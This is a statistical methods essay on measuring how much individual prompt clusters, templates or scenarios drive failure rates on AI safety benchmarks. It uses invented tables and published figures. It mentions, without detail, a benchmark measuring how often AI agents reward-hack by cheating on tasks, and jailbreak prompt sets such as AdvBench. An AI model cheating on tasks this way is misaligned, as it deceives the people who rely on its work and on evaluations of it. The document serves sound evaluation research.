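# Leave-cluster-out influence diagnostics for AI safety benchmarks

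## Why benchmark items are correlated and what Cook's distance measures

An influence diagnostic measures how much a statistical result changes when an analyst deletes part of the data and recalculates. A leave-cluster-out diagnostic deletes a whole cluster at once, where a cluster is a group of observations that tend to have similar outcomes. The best-known influence diagnostic, Cook's distance, dates from 1977 and deletes one observation at a time. Statisticians mostly use it to check regression models. AI safety benchmarks are a newer application of influence diagnostics. A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks that an evaluator gives to an AI model, with a rule for scoring each response as safe or unsafe. The main result is usually a failure rate, the share of responses scored as unsafe.

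The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of this kind for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task instead of doing it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report on the launch.

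If every scenario has equal weight, a scenario in which the agent cheats every time adds 1/25, or 4 percentage points, to the score. A score of 4.1% could therefore come from an agent that cheats about one time in 25 whatever the task, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and almost never in the other 24. Astra's 0.8% is what a single scenario would produce if the agent cheated there in one run out of five and nowhere else. The rate alone can't distinguish a general habit from a narrow flaw or a scenario with a faulty scoring rule. We can distinguish them by deleting the worst scenario, because the score stays near 4.1% if the agent has a general habit and falls to about 0.1% if the cheating is concentrated in that scenario.

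Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private, so an outsider who wanted to run that check would have to use the free data. Faisal describes that data as broken down by model and environment, which would allow deleting a whole environment but not a single scenario. The 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments, so each environment holds a little over two on average.

### Templates, repeated samples and the design effect

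An item is one prompt or task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. Benchmark builders rarely write every item from scratch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that they generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A template is a fixed wording or scenario whose details can be changed to produce several items, such as the same role-play with different dangerous substances. A model that refuses one version of the role-play will probably refuse the others, so outcomes within a template are correlated. Near-duplicate prompts, which appear even in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, are the extreme case.

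Evaluators add another layer when they draw repeated samples, which are several responses from the same model to the same item. Faisal says that each variant in the Gray Swan test ran five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The 4.1% score is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios presumably have several variants. The runs are then nested in variants, the variants in scenarios, and the scenarios in environments.

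Kaur takes an older example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 held-out prompts and counted four on which it produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted the prompts with bad responses rather than the bad responses themselves. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses went wrong. The rate per response, which is what a user of the model encounters, can't be calculated from the card. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent evidence would also overstate how much Anthropic had learned.

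By how much depends on the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ: the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. At ρ = 1 every outcome in a cluster is the same and the second observation adds nothing to the first. At ρ = 0 the clusters don't matter. To see what happens in between, take n outcomes, each with variance σ², in clusters of equal size m. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. Each outcome also has m − 1 partners in its own cluster, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ². Therefore

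$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in the last brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance of a mean under clustering to its variance for independent observations. Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, and 3.4 for m = 25 and the same ρ. In the second case the effective sample size is about 0.29n, so even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand prompts from forty templates carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

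The value ρ = 0.1 is illustrative, not measured from any safety benchmark. Such measurements are scarce, and Kaur found that none of nine public disclosures from frontier developers reported the dependence between responses. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula as though it were a real count, because the design effect is only an approximation for the variance. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between clusters, is more principled.

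### The clustered standard error

An analyst does not need to know ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the clustered standard error from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. With $d_{i,c}$ for the deviation of question i in cluster c, meaning its score minus the overall mean, the formula amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j>i}d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}.$$

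The naive standard error assumes that questions are independent. The triple sum adds up the products of the deviations from the mean for each pair of questions within a cluster. If two questions from one passage both score above the mean, or both below, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If the pairs show no pattern, the products roughly cancel. The triple sum is the covariance term of the design effect, calculated from observed products instead of an assumed ρ.

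On real results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, and with m = 10 that implies ρ of about 0.28, nearly three times Kaur's illustrative value. These results show that strong clustering happens in model evaluations, but all three are capability tests, and the ratio for a safety benchmark could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

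Miller also notes that when several answers are sampled for the same question, a standard error pooled over all the answers is wrong. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error.

The standard error formula assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a larger population of clusters. This assumption is tolerable for passages in a reading test, even if not strictly true. It is less plausible for 25 scenarios that a team of safety researchers came up with together, and the standard error then describes a poorly defined population.

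Miller's formulas cover one language model or a pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends them to any number. It uses a statistical model with a separate average for each language model and random effects for clusters and for questions within clusters. Any two scores in a cluster then have a fixed covariance, and summing it over all the pairs recovers Miller's triple sum in expectation. In simulations with 250 clusters, the clustered standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones.

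The agreement between the two methods depends on all clusters having the same internal correlation. Mandujano Reyes observes that the methods can disagree when internal correlation is much higher in some clusters than in others, and that this disagreement is a useful diagnostic. It indicates that the clusters are uneven but does not identify which one is responsible.

### Deletion, residual and leverage

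Cook's distance identifies particular data points. It comes from general regression statistics, and applying it to a safety benchmark is an adaptation rather than an established practice among evaluators.

The setting is ordinary linear regression, $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $y$ holds the $n$ outcomes, each row $x_i$ of $X$ holds the predictor values for one observation, $\beta$ holds the $p$ coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ holds the errors. On a benchmark, the outcome might be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, with attack type or prompt language as predictors. If the only predictor is a constant, $p = 1$ and the single coefficient is the failure rate.

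The residual $e_i$ is the observed outcome minus the fitted one. The leverage $h_i = x_i^T(X^TX)^{-1}x_i$ depends only on the predictor values and measures how strongly the fitted value for observation i follows its own outcome. The leverages add up to p. If each harm category has its own coefficient, an item in a category of 100 has leverage 1/100 and an item in a category of four has leverage 1/4, whatever the model answered.

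A large residual does not make an observation influential, because a single surprising answer among hundreds hardly moves a mean. High leverage doesn't do it either, if the outcome is just what the other data would predict. And a point with high leverage can pull the fit so far toward itself that its residual looks harmless. What matters is the two together, and the effect of deleting observation i has an exact expression:

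$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(i)}=\frac{(X^TX)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The bracketed subscript marks the estimate computed without observation i. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the original fit, so an analyst can compute the effect of all n deletions without refitting the model, which mattered a good deal in 1977.

When there are several coefficients the shift is a vector, perhaps with entries in different units, and R. Dennis Cook's contribution was a sensible way to turn it into one number:

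$$D_i=\frac{(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)^T X^TX\,(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

The outer factors of the first numerator are the change in the estimates when the item is deleted. The estimated variance of those estimates is $s^2(X^TX)^{-1}$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. Putting $X^TX$ in the middle and $s^2$ in the denominator therefore measures the change relative to the noise in the estimates. Dividing by p averages over the coefficients. On the right, the first fraction measures how far the outcome is from its fitted value, and the second measures the effect of leverage, which grows as $h_i$ approaches 1. When $h_i$ is exactly 1, as it is for the only item in a category, the formula is undefined because the remaining data don't determine that category's coefficient.

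For a plain failure rate, the model contains only a constant, so p = 1 and $D_i$ is the shift in the rate divided by the rate's naive standard error, then squared.

### What a templated benchmark breaks

Cook's distance in this form assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance. It also assumes that a single observation is the natural unit to delete.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 25 scenarios with five runs each, the agent fails in five of the 125 runs. All five failures could occur in the same scenario, or they could occur in five different scenarios.

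| | Five failures in one scenario | One failure in each of five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Naive standard error (percentage points) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Clustered standard error (percentage points) | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Cook's distance of each failing run | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Failure rate without one failing run | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Failure rate without one failing scenario | 0% | 3.3% |

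Cook's distance is the same in both columns because its formula uses each run's residual and leverage but not the scenario the run belongs to. An analyst could sort all 125 runs by Cook's distance without learning that one scenario accounts for the whole result.

The distances in the left-hand column contain two errors with opposite effects. Deleting one failing run leaves four copies of it in the data, so the rate moves by only 0.8 points, whereas deleting the whole scenario moves it by 4. This makes the influence look too small. TheTERM $s^2(X^TX)^{-1}$ is the variance for independent errors, which here is about a fifth of the clustered variance, so dividing by it makes each distance about five times too large. The two errors don't cancel, because the squared shift is too small by a factor of about 27. The net error could differ with other cluster sizes and values of ρ, so no fixed correction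 to the usual distances will repair them.

The deletion formula still holds when items are correlated, because it is algebra and applies to any data to which the analyst can fit the regression. However, correlation undermines both the scaling of Cook's distance and the choice of what to delete.

Equal variance also fails, even without templates, because a pass-or-fail outcome with failure probability π has variance π(1 − π). This is about 0.01 for an item the model fails 1% of the time and 0.25 for one it fails half the time. A benchmark that mixes such easy and hard attacks therefore has variances that differ by a factor of 25, and a single $s^2$ fits neither kind of item.

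### Uncertainty and influence

A clustered standard error estimates how much the failure rate would vary if someone drew a fresh set of scenarios. It differs between the two layouts in the table, 3.9 points against 1.6, but it does not identify which of the present scenarios the rate depends on.

Two benchmarks can have the same clustered standard error even if deleting one scenario changes the result much more in one than in the other. Suppose another invented benchmark has 25 scenarios, with ten runs each. The agent fails three times in each of twelve scenarios, seven times in each of another twelve, and five times in the last one. The failure rate is 50%, and the clustered standard error is again 3.9 points, but deleting any one scenario moves the rate by at most 0.8 points. In the earlier example, where all the failures were in one scenario, deleting that scenario lowered the rate by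 4 points, to zero.

When clusters are the same size, the squared clustered standard error of a mean is very nearly the sum of the squared shifts from deleting each cluster in turn. The cluster-jackknife variance is based on the same idea. A small clustered standard error therefore rules out a large shift from any one cluster, but a large standard error could be due to one cluster or many.

A published interval can sometimes help show whether the cheating was concentrated in a few scenarios. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, but does not explain how Gray Swan calculated it. It may have come from resampling, in which an analyst repeatedly draws 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, with repeats, and recomputes the score each time. If a single scenario accounted for nearly all the cheating, about 36% of those draws would miss it, and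 the lower end of a 95% interval would be close to zero. So if the interval came from resampling, its lower end of 1.2% is decent evidence that the cheating was spread over several scenarios. If the interval instead treats every run as independent, it would be the same however the cheating was distributed, and only deleting scenarios and recomputing the score could show whether a few of them accounted for most of it.

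## Choosing which cluster to delete

In a nested benchmark such as Gray Swan's, an analyst could delete one variant of a scenario, a whole scenario, or every scenario in an environment. Deleting one variant removes the problem if the agent cheats because of a badly worded instruction in that variant. But if the agent cheats because an environment leaves the answer key in a readable folder, deleting one scenario leaves the same flaw in the others, so each scenario seems to have little influence even though together they account for all the cheating.

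### Levels of grouping

Benchmarks made of prompts usually have up to four levels of clusters. The finest is the paraphrase set, which contains several wordings of one request. The next is the template, whose items are different requests in the same form. A harm category, such as cybercrime or self-harm, contains items on one subject from many templates. In benchmarks that pool prompts from older ones, the coarsest level is the source dataset.

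The correlation within a paraphrase set can be quite weak. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested filters meant to flag harmful prompts. In one test they disguised each of 620 harmful prompts in nine ways, and the median design effect was 1.8, which implies ρ of about 0.1. In another, a tool applied some 800 attack configurations to each of ten harmful requests. The design effect there was about 53, even though ρ was only about 0.06, because the clusters were so large. After they allowed for clustering, two of ten comparisons between jailbreak filters were no longer significant.

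Items built from the same template can be much more strongly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models, so the benchmark carries about as much information as 130 independent questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 100 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark built from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Neither benchmark is about safety, but the correlations differ so much across these two and BELLS-O that I wouldn't trust any default value.

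Items in a harm category often share a scoring problem as well as a subject. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve wordings of the instructions for the AI judge that scores responses. On the 100 copyright items in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the failure rate varied by 39.6 points depending on the wording. A judge that misreads copyright requests will do so whatever template they came from. But deleting a doubtful category may barely change the result. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) recomputed its main result without an "offensive" category whose labels a blinded checker had not found convincing, and the result changed by only 0.1 and 0.3 points for the two models tested.

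*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used source datasets as the clusters, deleting each of nine agent benchmarks in turn. The breakdown of score variance depended on which benchmark was deleted, and was sensitive to the loss of CORE-Bench Hard.

These levels don't always nest. In BELLS-O every base prompt goes through every attack technique, and the filters' worst failures depended on the technique. Their median detection rate for requests drawn as ASCII art was 11.6%. Deleting one base prompt removes one ASCII-art item and leaves 619 harmful ones, so an analyst who deleted only base prompts would miss this weakness. Responses from the same model can also form a cluster.

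### The coarsest plausible shared cause

A workable rule is to delete clusters at the coarsest level at which prompts plausibly share a cause of failure, then repeat the analysis one level finer and one level coarser. This rule adapts econometricians' advice about standard errors and is not an established convention among AI evaluators.

"Share a cause" has a precise form in a model that MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, use to explain correlation within clusters:

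$$u_{gi}=\lambda_{gi}\,\varepsilon_g+\varepsilon_{gi}.$$

Here $u_{gi}$ is the error for item i in cluster g, $\varepsilon_g$ is a shock common to the cluster, with variance 1, and $\varepsilon_{gi}$ is independent noise. The loading $\lambda_{gi}$ measures how strongly the shock affects that item. The errors for items i and j in the same cluster have covariance $\lambda_{gi}\lambda_{gj}$. On a safety benchmark, $\varepsilon_g$ might be a model's susceptibility to a particular role-play, and $\lambda_{gi}$ would be small for a version about nerve agents, because the model refuses those requests in any setting. To apply the rule, an analyst looks for the largest group in which a shared shock they can name would affect most of the items.

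Clustering at too fine a level understates influence, as deleting single runs did in the hypothetical 25-scenario benchmark, and makes standard errors too small. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (Cai, 2021) reports that false-positive rates in simulations have reached ten times the nominal rate.

If the clustering level is too coarse, there are few clusters, and each deletion discards many sound items. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for a clustered standard error. Deletions can be calculated with fewer, but with three clusters of equal size, each deletion removes a third of the data and the analysis becomes a comparison of subgroups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, had only three or four template groups and reported intervals at both the template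 and item levels, which seems the right response.

One rule of thumb in econometrics is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level, and another is to choose the level that gives the largest standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the coarsest level can be dangerous when clusters are few or very uneven. The second rule is more cautious, but it does not carry over to influence, because deleting more data usually moves an estimate further. An analyst who looked for the largest shift would nearly always choose the coarsest level.

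Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that researchers should decide whether to adjust based on substantive information about the data, not on whether the adjustment makes a difference. For a benchmark, this means writing down the suspected cause and the main clustering level before looking at any shifts, then reporting the neighbouring levels whatever the results.

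Comparing deletions at neighbouring levels helps to locate the cause. If deleting one template lowers a failure rate by 3 points, and deleting one paraphrase set within that template lowers it by nearly as much, the problem is probably in a single request. If deleting any one template has a small effect but deleting the whole harm category has a large one, the cause is more likely to be something the templates share, such as the judge's instructions.

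Some published evaluations check two levels of clustering. *SameFact* (2026), which gives models the same safety facts through different interfaces, resampled 43 template families and then 51 finer groups that split the families by context. It also left out each family in turn, and its main ordering of the results held up. This is the closest published precedent here for the rule, although it measured stability rather than Cook's distance. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, resampled 489 source clusters and repeated the analysis with 132 broader dependency groups.

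### Shared authors and generator models

The usual ways of scaling a cluster's influence assume that clusters are independent, as the clustered standard error does. MacKinnon and colleagues insist that researchers consider why independence would be plausible for a given grouping. For benchmarks it often isn't plausible, because one person or one language model may have written the items in many clusters.

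Adding a term to the model above shows the effect. Let $\eta_a$ be a shock with variance 1 common to everything author $a$ wrote, and let $\kappa_{gi}$ be its loading on item $i$ in cluster $g$. Items $i$ and $j$ by the same author in different clusters $g$ and $h$ then have covariance $\kappa_{gi}\kappa_{hj}$, but independence requires this to be zero. Deleting cluster $g$ leaves the shock in all the author's other clusters.

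In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model used as a filter detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts. Waibl and colleagues then had a model from outside the comparison paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts. The Mistral filter's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other filter's rate changed materially, so a general effect of paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the drop. Because the synthetic prompts came from all eleven harm categories, deleting any one category would have left most of Mistral's advantage in place.

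The model that selects the prompts may matter too. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which synthetic prompts went to human review, and the two Claude filters later had detection rates 19.6 and 12.2 points higher on the synthetic prompts than on the others, the largest gaps of any filter. The selection step also removed vague prompts, which could also have made the synthetic set easier to detect, but the median gap across 24 filters was only 2.8 points.

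*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a similar pattern in source texts for translation, where each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even across topics. A shared style doesn't necessarily affect scores, though. *DevBench* (2026) had three models from different developers generate 684 candidate coding tasks each. It found no evidence that models did better on tasks generated by their own developer's model, and the model rankings on the three subsets correlated at 0.91 or higher.

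An analyst who knows who or what wrote each item can also cluster items by writer and delete everything one writer contributed. This is impossible when a single generator wrote the whole set, as with the BELLS-O data for filtering model responses. Waibl and colleagues assume that paraphrasing worked for those data.

### Recovering clusters without labels

Many benchmarks don't record which template each item came from, so an analyst has to reconstruct the clusters from the items' wording, meaning or outcomes.

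Text similarity is based on shared words or character sequences. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching word sequences. Text similarity takes little compute, is easy to inspect, and works well for templates in which only a name or a substance changes. It tends to miss paraphrases, and two unrelated requests may score high because both start with the same long instruction.

Embeddings are vectors that a language model computes from texts, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can match paraphrases that have few words in common. However, the analyst must choose an embedding model and a similarity threshold, and similar meaning is only a proxy for a shared cause of failure.

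Outcome correlation is better suited to an influence analysis. If many models tend to fail the same two items, the items probably have something in common that affects the score, even if they are worded differently. However, measuring this correlation requires item-level results from many models.

We can use outcomes to check the other two methods. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) does this for tests taken by people. It compares three measures of similarity between test items (BLEU, cosine similarity and scores from a language model) with the correlations that remain between the items after a statistical model accounts for ability. The same check would suit a safety benchmark whose clusters come from embeddings.

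### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured duplication among AdvBench's 520 harmful requests by embedding each request with the small model MiniLM and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. It counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise.

At a threshold of 0.99, over 11% of AdvBench items had an almost exact copy. At 0.95, over 45% were near-identical to another item, and at 0.85 only about 11% were unique. For comparison, Golchin and Wetter drew a random sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and nearly 94% of that sample was unique at 0.85. Matching the size matters because an item in a larger set is more likely to have a near neighbour. HarmBench had less duplication than AdvBench, with 16% of items duplicated at 0.85,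 compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample matched to its size.

Many safety prompts open with the same few words, which can raise all the similarity scores. Golchin and Wetter chose MiniLM partly to limit this. The comparison with GSM8K can't rule out this effect entirely, because maths problems don't share those openings. Still, I find it hard to explain a gap between 11% and 94% that way, and the near-exact copies at 0.99 are a problem either way.

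For their tests of models, they used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one random item from each group of duplicates. This left 207 items from AdvBench, or one for every 2.5 in the original. It removed none of the 200 items in HarmBench's standard set, so that set has no clusters at 0.9 and a leave-cluster-out analysis would only delete single items. At 0.85, about 32 of the 200 fall into clusters.

An analyst must also decide how to handle chains, where A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C are not much alike. If a single link is enough for an item to join a cluster, a low similarity threshold can put most of a benchmark in one cluster. The table shows how this could affect a diagnosis, using invented failures and clusters on a benchmark the size of AdvBench. The model fails on 12 of the 520 items (2.3%), all of them requests for help with phishing.

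| Similarity threshold | Clusters containing the 12 failures | Failure rate after deleting one of those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Six pairs | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | Three groups of four | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | One group of 20 | 0% |
| 0.85 | One group of 460 | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.99, the failures look scattered, and deleting any one cluster changes the failure rate by at most 0.4 points. At 0.90, the same responses show a weakness confined to one cluster of 20 prompts, and deleting it brings the rate to zero. Deleting the largest cluster at 0.85 also brings the rate to zero, but that cluster has 460 of the 520 items and would contain all twelve failures more than a fifth of the time if they fell at random. Analysts who rely on recovered clusters should therefore test several thresholds and read the items in any cluster whose deletion substantially changes the rate.

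Duplicates also occur across datasets. Golchin and Wetter note that 25 of the 313 items in StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, come directly from AdvBench. Deleting AdvBench from a pool that includes both would leave the StrongREJECT copies of those 25 items in the pool.

### Embedding clusters in general benchmarks

AdvBench should not be taken as typical. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, looked for clusters in three general benchmarks while working out how far they could shrink them. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides items into k groups around k central points, on embeddings from a much larger model, and judged the result by its silhouette score. For one item, the silhouette is

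$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where a is the item's mean distance to the others in its cluster and b is its mean distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. The best average scores were 0.019 for IFEval, a test of instruction-following, 0.028 for GSM8K and 0.048 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At 0.02 an item is only about 2% closer to its own cluster than to the next one.

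K-means always returns k clusters, even when the data contain none. In IFEval, the clusters would have almost no basis in the embeddings, yet deleting them one at a time would still produce plausible influence values. An analyst should therefore calculate the silhouette score before deleting any clusters.

These scores don't rule out duplicates. Das and colleagues tried at most 30 clusters on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, so the clusters averaged about 44 problems or more, and scattered near-identical pairs would hardly have affected the score. Template clusters are usually small, so the pairwise threshold in *Intent Laundering*, which detects copies, is a better starting point for a safety benchmark than a method that groups problems by broad theme.

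### Correlated outcomes across models

The earliest detailed work on outcome clusters covered here is Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues' *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024). They used four general benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models for each. They represented each prompt as a vector of the models' scores on it and clustered the vectors. As a control, they shuffled each model's scores across the prompts, which keeps the model's average but removes any connection between prompts.

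On three of the benchmarks the silhouette scores were 0.52, 0.54 and 0.61, against 0.21 to 0.29 after shuffling. On the fourth, the news summarisation set CNN/Daily Mail, the scores were close, at 0.25 against 0.21. When Ailem and colleagues reweighted prompts by cluster, some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and the top two models swapped places in about half of them on the reasoning benchmark ANLI, while there were almost no reversals on CNN/Daily Mail.

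Similarity of meaning explained little of the similarity in prompts' outcomes. Prompts with similar embeddings were significantly more likely to have similar outcomes only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, people had written down why a model got each item wrong, for example that it couldn't do the arithmetic, and items with similar explanations tended to have similar outcomes. This is a good reason to define clusters by cause of failure and not to rely on embeddings alone.

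The shuffling also removes differences in difficulty, so high silhouettes may partly reflect a division into easy and hard prompts. Two prompts that every model passes, for example, have identical vectors even if they have nothing else in common.

A better measure first removes the effects of model ability and item difficulty. An item response model estimates the probability $P_i(\theta_m)$ that model m, with ability $\theta_m$, passes item i. Yen's Q3 is the correlation, across models, between the residuals $y_{im}-P_i(\theta_m)$ for two items, where $y_{im}$ is the actual outcome. It should be near zero if the items are locally independent, which *AI Cartography* (2026) defines as having independent outcomes once the underlying abilities are known. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found an average Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about 1% of pairs above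 0.20, probably because of shared templates or topics. Ailem and colleagues found strong clusters on the same benchmark. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that difficulty explains much of that clustering.

Item-level results for safety benchmarks are becoming available. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses results from 77 models on HarmBench's 400 items and from 82 models on the larger AIR-Bench 2024. But 400 items make 79,800 item pairs, and with 77 models about 300 of those pairs would correlate above 0.3 by chance.

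Low failure rates are another obstacle. Golchin and Wetter found an average failure rate of 3.86% across ten models on the original wording of the 207 AdvBench items. That is about 80 failures, so at least 127 items never produced one. The outcomes for those items are constant, so they can't be correlated with anything.

Analysts should form the clusters without using results from the model under evaluation. Otherwise they may group items because this model failed them, delete the group, and find that the failure rate falls.

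### Averaging within clusters first

Some evaluators avoid the problem by reducing each cluster to a single number. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models refer people to professional help when they disclose symptoms of depression or anxiety. Their 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, each in five wordings. They averaged the results for each symptom and ran paired t-tests on the 42 averages to test whether a change of context, such as having the model play a fictional character, altered the referral rate.

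Benson and colleagues call this conservative because, they write, it assumes a correlation of 1.0 between all samples for a symptom. I think that's mistaken. With m prompts per symptom, the variance of one average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right],$$

and the t-test estimates it from the observed spread of the 42 averages, whatever ρ happens to be. If ρ is zero, the averages are less variable and the standard error shrinks accordingly. The only real cost is that the test has 41 degrees of freedom instead of 839, which makes little difference.

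The method assumes that the 42 symptoms are independent. This is debatable, since all eight models referred users to doctors more often for physical symptoms such as dizziness, and to therapists more often for emotional ones. The next level down would be the paraphrase sets, 168 groups of five. The next level up might be physical and emotional symptoms, but with only two groups there is little point in deleting either.

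Averaging also gives every cluster the same weight. This makes no difference here, because each symptom has 20 prompts, but it can matter a great deal when cluster sizes differ. If a model failed only on a group of 20 near-duplicates in AdvBench, its failure rate would be 3.8% per item, which measures performance on the benchmark as written, but 0.5% per group, with 207 groups, which measures performance across distinct requests. Averaging can also hide the effect of severity, because a model that fails only at the highest level gets the same average as one that fails a quarter of the time at every level.

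Averaging within each cluster does not remove influence, because one extreme symptom among the 42 can still move the result. But it simplifies the diagnosis, because each observation is now a whole cluster. When the clusters are independent and of equal size, the ordinary Cook's distance for a mean therefore deletes the right unit and divides by a suitable variance.

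## Calculating the influence of a cluster

Templates in a benchmark are rarely all the same size, and the effect of deleting one depends on both its size and how often the model fails on its prompts. In an invented benchmark of 200 prompts built from ten templates, a model gives 18 unsafe responses, a failure rate of 9%.

| Template | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate in the template | Failure rate without the template | Shift (points) |
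|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | 10% | 8.33% | +0.67 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 5% | 10.00% | −1.00 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 80% | 5.26% | +3.74 |
| D to J (each) | 10 | 0 | 0% | 9.47% | −0.47 |

Templates A and C contribute eight failures each, but the model fails on one in ten of A's prompts, which is close to the overall rate, and on eight in ten of C's. Removing C lowers the model's failure rate to little more than half the published figure.

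### A failure rate

Write N for the number of prompts and $N_g$ for the number in cluster g. Let $\bar y_g$ be the failure rate inside the cluster and $\bar y_{(g)}$ the rate in the rest of the benchmark, which is the leave-cluster-out estimate. The full rate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\bar y=\frac{N_g}{N}\,\bar y_g+\left(1-\frac{N_g}{N}\right)\bar y_{(g)}.$$

Subtracting $\bar y_{(g)}$ from both sides gives the shift:

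$$\bar y-\bar y_{(g)}=\frac{N_g}{N}\left(\bar y_g-\bar y_{(g)}\right).$$

The shift is the cluster's share of the prompts multiplied by the gap between its failure rate and the failure rate on all other prompts. Template C has 5% of the prompts and a gap of 74.7 points, so its shift is 3.74 points. Template A has 40% of the prompts but a gap of only 1.67 points, so its shift is 0.67 points. The sign is worth keeping because a positive shift means the cluster raises the overall failure rate, and a squared distance would lose that information.

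Multiplying a cluster's share of the prompts by the difference between its failure rate and the full rate understates its influence. Template A's failure rate is 1 point above the full rate, and 40% of that is 0.4 points, but the true shift is 0.67 points. The full rate includes A's prompts, so it is closer to A's rate than the rate for the rest of the benchmark is. To start from the full rate, an analyst can use the equivalent formula $N_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)/(N-N_g)$.

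Some benchmarks weight clusters equally, as Gray Swan does with its scenarios. The share $N_g/N$ then becomes 1/G, where G is the number of clusters, and $\bar y_{(g)}$ becomes the average of the other clusters' rates. On the invented benchmark, the equally weighted rate is 9.5%, and deleting C lowers it to 1.7%. C's influence rises from 3.7 points to 7.8, even though the responses are the same. Influence depends on how the rate is estimated as well as on the data, so the calculation should use the same weighting as the headline figure.

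### A difference between two models

Safety evaluators often care less about a single rate than about which of two models is safer. If both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and analysing the differences. The deletion formula applies to those differences unchanged:

$$\bar d-\bar d_{(g)}=\frac{N_g}{N}\left(\bar d_g-\bar d_{(g)}\right),$$

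where $\bar d$ is the mean difference.

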